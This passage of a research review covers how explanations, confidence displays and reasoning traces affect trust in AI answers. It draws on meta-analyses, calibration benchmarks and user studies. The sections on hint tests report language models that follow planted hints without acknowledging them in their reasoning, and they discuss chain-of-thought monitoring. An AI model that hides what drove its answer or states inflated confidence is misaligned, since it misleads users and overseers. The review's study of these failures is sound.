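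Weak methods may not explain the larger gains. Judging by Haag's statistics, studies with a high risk of bias supplied only nine of the 68 results. When Haag compared explained AI with no AI, studies with a low risk of bias reported larger gains (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37), although chance could explain the difference. If weak methods generally exaggerated the benefits, the low-risk studies should have reported smaller gains.

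The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49), but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide, so some types may still work better than others. The pooled evidence provides no support for Cau and Spano's promising result for counterfactual explanations in loan decisions.

Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on cognitive fit, or how well its form suits the task. For example, a counterfactual explanation might help someone learn how a system works but slow down someone who only has to sort cases quickly. The idea is plausible, but Haag did not measure fit. The three explanation types also don't separate explanations that let people check an answer from those that don't, which is the distinction Fok and Weld thought decisive. A list of important features, for instance, might let people check one kind of answer but not another.

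The explanation types also don't cover a chatbot's written argument very well. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with LSAT questions, GPT-5's comments on the answer options greatly improved accuracy. This is only one small experiment, but Haag's average is weak evidence against its result because it comes from explanations very different from GPT-5's comments.

### When people and AI decide together

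*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people working with an AI to the people alone and the AI alone. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.23 standard deviations).

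They also compared experiments that showed an explanation or the AI's confidence with experiments that did not. A negative number means that people working with the AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

| Display | Average with it | Average without it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| AI's confidence | −0.12 | −0.29 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to these displays and more to the choice of task and how people and AI divide it.

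Vaccaro and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's. Haag compared people who saw an explanation with people in the same experiment who did not, while Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for instance, a real benefit could disappear from the averages.

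A much clearer pattern concerned who was better at the task. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI alone outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One of the pooled papers, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows both outcomes with the same interface and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
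| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, people who could recognise most of the birds in one task could reject many of the AI's mistakes, while people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had little basis for overruling the AI and lost accuracy when they did.

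### More trust without much better decisions

The pooled results for trust and for decisions are compatible. People may trust a system more and still accept the same answers. Even if they accept more of its answers, their accuracy may hardly change.

The table shows how two explanations change accuracy on questions with two options. One makes people accept 5 percentage points more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The other makes them accept 5 points more of the right answers and 5 points fewer of the wrong ones.

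| AI's accuracy | People accept more of all answers | People accept more right and fewer wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | no change | +5 points |
| 65% | +1.5 points | +5 points |
| 90% | +4 points | +5 points |

If the standard deviation is 15 points, a gain of 1.5 points is 0.10 standard deviations, almost exactly Haag's average. Explanations could therefore have produced all of that gain without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. A gain of 5 points would be 0.33 standard deviations, about twice the top of Haag's confidence interval, so explanations probably don't improve people's judgement that much on average.

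Overall accuracy can't show whether explanations slightly improve trust calibration. That requires separate accuracy figures for when the AI is right and when it is wrong, because the two can move in opposite directions, as they did for the beer reviews that Bansal and colleagues studied. Haag pooled only overall accuracy and lists trust calibration among the outcomes left out.

Explanations may raise trust by making people feel that they understand the AI. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), greater perceived understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust from explanations. But people can feel that they understand an AI without being able to find its mistakes.

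### Uncertainty displays

Nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis of how uncertainty displays affect trust in AI answers. The comparison by Vaccaro and colleagues comes closest, but it covers performance rather than trust. Performance was better on average when the AI's confidence was shown, but the averages come from different experiments and the difference could easily be due to chance.

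The two meta-analyses of explanations don't fill this gap, partly because they classify confidence scores differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, while Haag counted an AI that gave a confidence score with its answer as an AI without explanations. A benefit from confidence scores would therefore make explanations look more useful in the first analysis and less useful in the second.

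*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies of human sources and found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report imprecise data*, 27 of the 28 experiments used made-up news texts, so readers had no history with the source and little reason to care whether it was right.

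The kind of uncertainty may matter. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility (d = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts had a negative effect (d = −0.12). Both effects are tiny, which fits the earlier experiments on official statistics, where stating doubt harmed trust less than feared.

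A meta-analysis of AI uncertainty displays would need to record whether the displayed confidence matched the AI's accuracy. In several of the experiments described earlier, the researchers deliberately mismatched the two, and including those experiments in a simple average would understate the effect an accurate display can have.

### Procedural information

There is also no meta-analysis specifically on explanations of how a result came about. *The transparency dilemma* (2025) pools Schilke and Reimann's own experiments on admitting to AI use. Admitting it reduced trust even among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, though by less. Pooling one team's experiments makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show whether other teams would find the same thing. The experiments also measured trust in the person using AI, not in an AI's answer.

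Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results from more than 119,000 people on whether they accept AI in place of a human. They examined transparency among other features, but their summary lists capability, role, range of expertise and human likeness, not transparency, as the features that matter most. Acceptance here includes attitudes as well as use, so it is broader than either trust or reliance.

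*Transparency Features in Robo-Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026) reviews automated investment advice, including disclosures about an algorithm's past performance and about human oversight. It is an early working draft, marked as not for citation without permission, and it does not calculate a pooled effect. Jonaityte retrieved 1,000 records but based the empirical claims on seven papers read in full, some of which did not test transparency directly. In one, a simple summary of an algorithm's performance raised trust without making people follow its advice less, but a more detailed version made them follow it less. In another, involving a human in automated decisions made people more willing to use them but made the decisions less accurate. These are examples of how disclosure can backfire, but seven varied papers are not enough to establish how often it does.

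Kizilcec's main prediction is that procedural information helps people who are disappointed with their result. Pooling more experiments would not by itself test this, because few of the later ones recorded what result people had expected. Without that, a meta-analysis can only average disappointed and satisfied people together, and in Kizilcec's own data that average showed no significant effect.

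## Tests of whether the displayed reasoning and confidence are accurate

Researchers can also test, without any users, whether a model's displayed reasoning shows what determined its answer and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### Planting a hint

The true cause of a model's answer is hard to observe, so researchers introduce one themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful displayed reasoning should mention it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They found that models followed cues such as an expert's supposed opinion, then gave reasoning that didn't mention them.

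Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write a long reasoning trace before answering. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, the hint appeared in the trace 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so length is not a sign that a trace includes what influenced the answer.

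Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 10,276 cases. An AI judge found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. It also depended on the hint:

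| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The two hints acknowledged least often in the traces resemble things that happen in ordinary conversations. Someone might tell a chatbot "I think applications close on 12 March", or return to a question it has already answered. The chatbot might then argue for that date, or for its earlier answer, without mentioning what influenced it.

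These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young also scored the traces with a keyword search and used a panel of AI judges for unclear cases. This raised the acknowledgement rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%, probably because a keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the first judge checked whether the reasoning relied on the professor's view. Young's main figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

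Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, 2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model argued for "yes" both times. Each argument looked coherent, so someone who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

### When traces are informative

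Most of these hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing out any reasoning. The written reasoning should reveal more when the model needs it to reach the answer.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning shows when they use a clue to reach an answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out, for example by adding 4,002 to the number of characters in a phrase. Among 21,272 responses to clues that were too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the steps of working it out.

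Requiring a trace to show how the model reached its answer is a looser standard than requiring it to mention the clue. METR illustrates this with an invented trace for the clue "7 + 8 × 2". The trace falsely attributes the numbers to a dream, but it then multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, so a reader can still see how the model reached 23. When METR required traces to acknowledge the clue, they did not reliably do so, even for complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

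Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave models hints pointing to wrong answers and measured how much more often the models chose those answers without mentioning the hint. Simple hints raised this rate by 3 to 38 percentage points, with the largest increase in GPT-5.5. Hints that required a calculation raised it by at most five points, and models that followed them usually wrote the calculation out. The smaller increase may be partly because models ignored hints they could not work out, which would not make their reasoning traces more faithful.

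Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained small programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through a trace. On questions that mainly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, while the text still read as if the model were deciding. On graduate-level science questions, the text lagged less behind the probes in revealing the answer, especially for R1.

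Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed large shifts in the answer the model favoured, so the hesitations in a trace may be real signs of uncertainty. But the researchers got inconsistent results on whether hesitations coincided with the shifts, and their study leaves open whether readers could use hesitations to spot wrong answers.

### Faithful reasoning and checkable reasoning

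Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the grant deadline is probably 12 March, and the chatbot agrees only because of that remark. It explains that the scheme opened on 12 February and the rules allow four weeks. This explanation is unfaithful, but the user can look up the opening date and the rules, and if both are as described, the deadline is right. In a faithful explanation, the chatbot would say that it was going along with the user. That would be no evidence for the date, but it would warn the user to check it.

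Faithfulness matters most when the reader can't check the argument. Someone who can't follow a physics solution might still want to know whether the model worked the answer out or copied it from a hint, and they can learn this only from a faithful trace. For a reader who can follow the solution, the soundness of each step matters more. Lim and colleagues point out that a trace can be accurate, faithful and detailed and still make errors hard to find.

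The hint test may also make reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman, 2025) found that a hint could change a model's answer by changing its written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The reader then sees the argument that led to the answer, but not that the hint prompted it. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had more room to write, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

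### Summaries of traces

Users of the best-known chatbots rarely see a full trace; Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead. This makes some test results harder to interpret. For instance, if Dhoot and Hao saw only summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, some hints may have appeared in the full trace but not in the summary.

A good summary of a reasoning trace saves the reader work. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that full traces were long, repetitive and hard to follow. They also struggled to connect premises to conclusions when a model corrected itself. In *ReTrace* (2025), people described a model's strategy better when shown a diagram of the trace than when shown the raw text (median scores of 1.5 and 1.0 on a three-point scale).

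However, the self-corrections that confuse readers may also be the best signs of uncertainty. A tidy summary is likely to remove them, as the summary of R1's solution to the integral did.

The final answer isn't a reliable substitute for the trace either. Young found keywords related to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised, but the prompt told them to select one option, so some answers may have been too short to mention a hint. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that final answers also often contain reasoning that was not in the trace. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, which covers six models, reports that reasoning in a visible answer differs systematically from reasoning in a trace,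 including in how the model checks its work and backtracks.

### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

A well-calibrated model gets about eight in ten answers right when it states 80% confidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra fell far short of this standard on research mathematics. They asked it to choose open geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate its chance for each. They then removed unsuitable problems, and the model solved nine of the remaining 87.

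| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's estimates of its chance of solving each problem averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of them. The estimates were still informative, because the model solved a larger share of the problems with higher estimates, except in the top band, which contained only one problem. Their discrimination between solved and unsolved problems was 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model solved only nine problems, so a rough 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.9, and some of the nine had closely related solutions.

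This was an unusually hard test of calibration. Open problems are hard to solve, and the model had to predict its success before it started work, whereas a chatbot usually states confidence in an answer it has already found. The model also picked the problems itself, and if it overestimates its chances on some and underestimates them on others, it will tend to pick the ones it overestimates.

On multiple-choice questions, the best models do far better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and had them state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The questions covered calculations, physical scenarios and exact words from books. Some were about details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

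The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would average 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

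The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a poor score does not prove that a model is badly calibrated. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, worse than the random guesser. The researchers also compared average confidence with accuracy, which gives clearer evidence of calibration. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical scenarios and words from books, while Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question.

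### Confidence in words and the effect of training

Models also convey confidence through their wording. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had an AI judge rate how decisive each step of a trace sounded, from 0 to 1. These are the results for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model:

| Type of question | Right answers | Average decisiveness |
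|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 86.9% | 0.75 |
| Legal reasoning | 82.3% | 0.62 |
| Multi-step reasoning about stories and situations | 65.3% | 0.54 |
| Graduate-level questions | 46.7% | 0.68 |
| Very hard expert questions | 11.2% | 0.55 |

QwQ-32B sounded more decisive on the graduate-level questions than on the legal ones, although it got far fewer of them right. A decisive tone is not a stated probability, and a model can have high confidence in each step without having high confidence in the answer. Still, QwQ-32B's tone would have given readers little warning of how badly it did on the hardest questions.

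Gani and colleagues mainly compared the confidence expressed in a model's wording with its internal confidence. They found that training a model to reason did not by itself bring the two closer together, and prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed with reasoning models. But their three ways of estimating internal confidence often gave different results for the same trace, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain.

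More reasoning may improve the confidence percentages a model states. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. More accurate answers could account for some of this improvement.

Training on human ratings can make a model's confidence less accurate. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that it distorts a model's internal probabilities, and the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested penalised hedged answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models trained to follow instructions may state nearly full confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It also describes an attempt to train the small model Gemma 3 4B to state confidence that reflected how consistently it gave the same answer. The preregistered version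 failed, and the researchers got a better result only after changing the method.

### Uninformative or misread

When a display fails to help people in an experiment, it may have contained no useful information, or people may have misread or ignored it. Suppose a chatbot gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and flags 40 of the 100 as doubtful. In one version, it flags 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones. In another, it flags 16 wrong answers and 24 right ones, which is 40% of each, so the flags don't help identify the wrong answers. If people ignore the flags, both versions produce the same results. Explaining the flags to users could help in the first version but not in the second, where the developer has to improve the flags themselves.

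Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring how well the display separates right answers from wrong ones before they show it to anyone. Steyvers and colleagues did this and found that the models' own probabilities contained information that users were missing. The hedges in the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues were random, so they didn't indicate whether an answer was right. For explanations, the equivalent check is whether convincing ones accompany right answers more often than wrong ones, as in the earlier probability example.

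A mathematician with a list of 87 problems could use ChatGPT's estimates to decide which to try first, even though the percentages were far too high. But a chatbot user who sees a single answer marked 80% has nothing to rank it against and will probably take the number literally. With enough past results, a developer could replace each stated percentage with the success rate usually observed at that percentage. In the mathematics study, the display would then have shown something closer to 38% when ChatGPT gave a chance of 80 to 89%.

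## Real conversations, surveys and interviews

Outside the experiments, a handful of companies, rather than researchers, decide what people see, and they have had their own reasons for showing or hiding a model's reasoning.

### What companies show, and why

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It decided to show users a model-written summary of o1's reasoning instead of the raw trace, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the traces for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. It argued that monitoring works only if the company doesn't train the traces to follow its policies or please users. Untrained traces may contain things a company doesn't want users to read, so OpenAI hid them. It acknowledged that hiding them had disadvantages, and said it had taught the model to repeat any useful ideas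 from the trace in its answer.

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison interpreted "competitive advantage" as stopping rivals from training their own models on the reasoning traces. He was unhappy with OpenAI's decision to hide the traces.

Five months later, Anthropic did the opposite, announcing in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would see the raw reasoning trace. It expected this to help users understand and check answers. It added that its researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception, and that people often enjoyed watching the model work. Anthropic also warned that the reasoning could be wrong or half-formed, and might not reflect what determined the answer. People could study it to find ways around Claude's safeguards. More speculatively,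 a model might start to hide some of its reasoning if it learned that it was being shown.

Anthropic soon changed course. By mid-2025, it was telling developers in *Extended thinking* that Claude 4 models returned only a summary, to prevent misuse. The current rules for developers, in Anthropic's *Thinking*, are stricter:

- No setting returns the raw trace.
- Recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text at all unless the developer asks for a summary.
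- A different model writes the summary.
- Some models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

These rules cover software that developers build on Claude, and Anthropic's own app may differ. In *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic explains that it encrypts the reasoning to stop others from training models on it without permission.

Google also gives developers summaries of Gemini's reasoning, according to *Gemini thinking*. When these replaced the raw reasoning in AI Studio, Google's developer tool, some developers complained in a forum thread called *Massive Regression*. One wrote that every summary had become a variation on "I started working on this". Another said they could no longer check whether Gemini had understood its instructions.

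Most of these reasons concern safety or competition. Only the first reason Anthropic gave in 2025 was about whether users could check an answer. The experiments show little about what users lose when they get a summary instead. Palod and colleagues compared the two displays, but with only about 25 people in each group.

Google explains in *View related sources from Gemini Apps* that a Sources button appears with only some of Gemini's answers, and that its links lead to content "related to parts of Gemini's response". A related page may help someone check a grant deadline, but it doesn't necessarily show where Gemini got the date. In 2024, Google described another button that compared an answer with Google Search results. It highlighted a statement in green if the search found similar content and in orange if it found content that was probably different. Google warned that the linked page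 was not necessarily the one Gemini had used.

Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. Google also warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources. A chatbot's claim that it searched the housing agency's website may therefore be as unreliable as the date it gives.

### How users reply to chatbots

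Biswas and Lin examined what people wrote after reading a chatbot's answer, using two collections of real conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that users made public, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them for research. Together, the collections supplied 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations.

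An AI model sorted the users' messages into four groups:

| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Carries on without questioning the answer | "Which documents do I need to apply?" |
| Checking | Asks for evidence or confirmation | "Where does it say that?" |
| Challenging | Disputes the answer or offers a correction | "The notice says Monday." |
| Not qualifying | Doesn't respond to a claim that someone could check | "Now write me a poem." |

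About three-quarters of the pairs (368,644) fell into the first three groups, and Biswas and Lin based most of their analysis on these. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. One person reviewed samples of the labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but only 81% of the "accepting" labels.

Software flagged 31.9% of these answers as invoking research, experts, reports or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. In a check of about 20 flagged answers, however, only 67% really invoked an authority, which would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1. Flagged answers were barely more likely than others to include a link (correlation 0.03).

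The 1.33% doesn't measure the share of answers in which users saw a link, because the saved conversations leave out some of what was on the screen. The figure was only 0.5% for Perplexity, a search service known for citing its sources, so the records have probably lost many links. The oldest conversations date from April 2023 and are therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots link to sources now.

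### Wording that goes with checking

Biswas and Lin then tested whether users were more likely to check or challenge answers with certain features. They adjusted for the conversation's opening topic and purpose, the AI model, the answer's length and its position in the conversation.

Their results are ratios. If users check 10 ordinary answers for every 70 they accept, a ratio of 1.10 means they check 11 answers with the feature for every 70 they accept. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

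| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) | 1.04 (1.01–1.07) |
| Confident wording | 0.96 (0.84–1.11) | 1.08 (1.05–1.11) |
| Appeal to research, experts or another authority | 1.18 (1.04–1.35) | 1.07 (1.04–1.10) |
| Suggestion to check the answer | 1.23 (1.18–1.28) | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 (1.33–1.64) | 1.67 (1.51–1.84) |
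| Refusal | 1.83 (1.59–2.10) | 2.09 (1.82–2.39) |
| Reasoning trace | 1.21 (0.90–1.63) | 1.28 (1.24–1.33) |
| Web address | 1.73 (1.51–1.99) | 1.86 (1.68–2.07) |

The figures for web addresses come from a simpler model, because so few answers contained one.

Uncertain wording was the only feature associated significantly more with checking an answer than with challenging it, and the difference was small. Most of the other features were associated with more of both. The opening message's topic and purpose, together with the answer's position in the conversation, predicted users' replies better than the features did. Both sets of predictors were weak, scoring 0.59 and 0.55 respectively on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

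These are all associations, so the table doesn't show that adding web addresses makes users 86% more likely to object. A chatbot may hedge more on difficult questions, and users may check the answers to those questions regardless. People who care about evidence may ask for links and then question what they get. The adjustments don't rule out these explanations, because two questions on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty and importance.

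The reasoning traces show how much the associations can depend on whose conversations researchers study:

| Collection | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting | Checking, relative to challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareChat | 1.32 | 1.50 | 0.88 (0.82–0.94) |
| WildChat | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.16 (1.05–1.28) |

In ShareChat, users questioned answers with a trace more often than answers without one, and challenges increased more than checks. In WildChat, users checked answers with a trace about as often as other answers but challenged them less, so checks made up a larger share of the questioning.

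Biswas and Lin point out that the collections differ in their users, AI models and file formats. People may also choose to publish a conversation because they caught the chatbot in a mistake, which would lead to more challenges in ShareChat. Neither collection can show whether a visible trace makes a typical user more sceptical.

The pattern was similar for uncertain wording in technical conversations. It favoured checking over challenging by a ratio of 1.26, the strongest such result in the study, but mainly because users challenged hedged answers less often (0.86). They checked them only slightly more (1.08). One possible reason is that a weaker claim, such as "this may be a driver problem", gives users less to dispute.

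### Sceptical conversations

In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. These conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task.

After checking or challenging one answer, users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of this difference arose because users were more sceptical in some conversations than in others, so it doesn't show that doubting one answer makes people suspicious of later ones. When Biswas and Lin compared answers within the same conversation, the difference was close to zero in conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges and 3.9 points in those with at least ten.

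An average can therefore give the wrong idea of who needs help. If a new display raised the rate of checking from 28% to 30%, the extra checks might all come from people who already questioned most answers, while those who accepted every answer continued to do so.

### Checks that leave no record

Suppose someone gets a grant deadline from a chatbot, calls the agency to confirm it, and then asks the chatbot which documents to send. Biswas and Lin would count this person as accepting the answer. If the agency gives a different date and the person corrects the chatbot, Biswas and Lin would count that as a challenge. If the person gives up on the chatbot and never replies, the answer doesn't enter the data.

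These hidden checks matter because hedges may work mainly by sending people to other sources. In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges searched the web more often when an answer contained one. A saved conversation would not show most of that extra searching. The ratio of 1.10 for uncertain wording could therefore understate how much hedges encourage checking, even if the association were entirely causal.

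The records also don't show which answers were right, so it's unclear whether more checking was useful or wasted time on answers that were already correct.

### What users report

Surveys can capture the checking people do outside the chat, as long as they remember and report it accurately. Before their experiment on confidence displays, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. 94.7% said they verified answers sometimes but not always, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did.

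The 94.7% covers everyone between "never" and "always", including people who rarely check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites two other surveys that suggest less checking. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. In the other, by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. The three results are compatible, because someone who checks one answer in five could belong to the majority in each survey.

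In the survey by Warren and colleagues, people most often checked AI answers by looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the AI provided, and reading what other people had written about the topic online. None of these checks would appear in the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied. Asking the AI how confident it was would appear there, but it was among the least common checks, as was comparing answers from several chatbots.

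People checked mainly to make sure that information was accurate for their own use (58.5%) or before sharing it (52.2%). About 39% mentioned important or high-stakes subjects. On average, people neither agreed nor disagreed that checking took too much time, or that they assumed answers were accurate until proven otherwise.

Warren and colleagues also asked directly about transparency. Only 10.1% of respondents thought chatbots gave them "very much" of the information they needed to judge whether an answer was trustworthy, while 30.9% chose "quite a bit" and 43.3% "somewhat". Many considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident, especially about health (79%), legal matters (77%) and finances (72%). For everyday needs such as recipes and travel plans, 59% considered it important.

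Many people want to know when a chatbot is uncertain, but few ask. This may be because users have to suspect a problem before they think to ask, so a warning can help those who don't suspect one. Users may also doubt that a chatbot can judge its own uncertainty, which would have been reasonable given how poorly some models do so.

Nearly everyone (95.4%) was at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. They seem to have been overconfident, since a similar sample in the later experiment rated right answers as only slightly more accurate than wrong ones. However, participants in the experiment judged a screenshot, while people at home can look things up.

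### What "85% confident" means

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for confidence displays. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. Applied to the grant deadline, their readings would lead to different decisions:

| How a user reads "85% confident" | What the user might do |
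|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Call the agency if missing the deadline would be costly |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Trust the date but suspect some other detail |
| The answer matches its source closely | Trust the date if the source is reliable and up to date |
| The AI has already verified the answer | Apply without checking anything |

The last reading is the most worrying. One participant explained that if the AI was very confident, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." This person would skip checking an answer because of a high confidence figure, even though the model may not have checked it either. Developers usually intend the first reading, but even that one misleads users if the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

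Eight young people are too few to show how common each reading is, but their responses show that a display can mislead someone even if its number is accurate, and that a developer who has calibrated the number still has to explain it. Several participants asked for an explanation of how the AI had arrived at the figure. One suggested putting the doubtful parts of an answer in bold so that users would know what to fact-check.

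Participants found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable. They reacted very differently to high confidence in a wrong answer. One expected to be "very mad" and said they would probably stop using AI. People may not act as they predict, though. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students went on following an assistant that had misled them in every conversation.

Their views on sources were also mixed. Participants saw sources as proof they could inspect themselves, but one admitted they probably didn't read them when in a rush, and another had followed links to websites that didn't exist. The same participant thought a link made it seem that the AI had "actually" done research. If users react this way, a link may increase their trust even if they don't open it.

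### Trust after a hallucination

Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, to describe in their own words how hallucinations had affected their trust. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used ChatGPT as its example. Five participants had never used such a chatbot and answered few of the questions.

Among the rest, 68% said they had come across a hallucination. No change in trust was reported by 49%, a small loss by 20% and a significant loss by 31%. Some of those who reported no change may never have noticed an error, and others had been sceptical from the beginning. Only six people expressed unrestricted trust.

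The survey showed participants a single example of a hallucination, which seems to have made some of them trust AI less. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure", and another considered giving up ChatGPT. The example came with no information about how often hallucinations occur, so these participants doubted right and wrong answers alike.

About 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," one wrote, "but if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%." This is a sensible rule for deciding when to check an answer. Someone who thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right can reasonably use it to choose a film without checking, but verify it before taking a medicine. The percentages don't make sense as literal estimates of accuracy, because an answer doesn't become more accurate when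 less depends on it.

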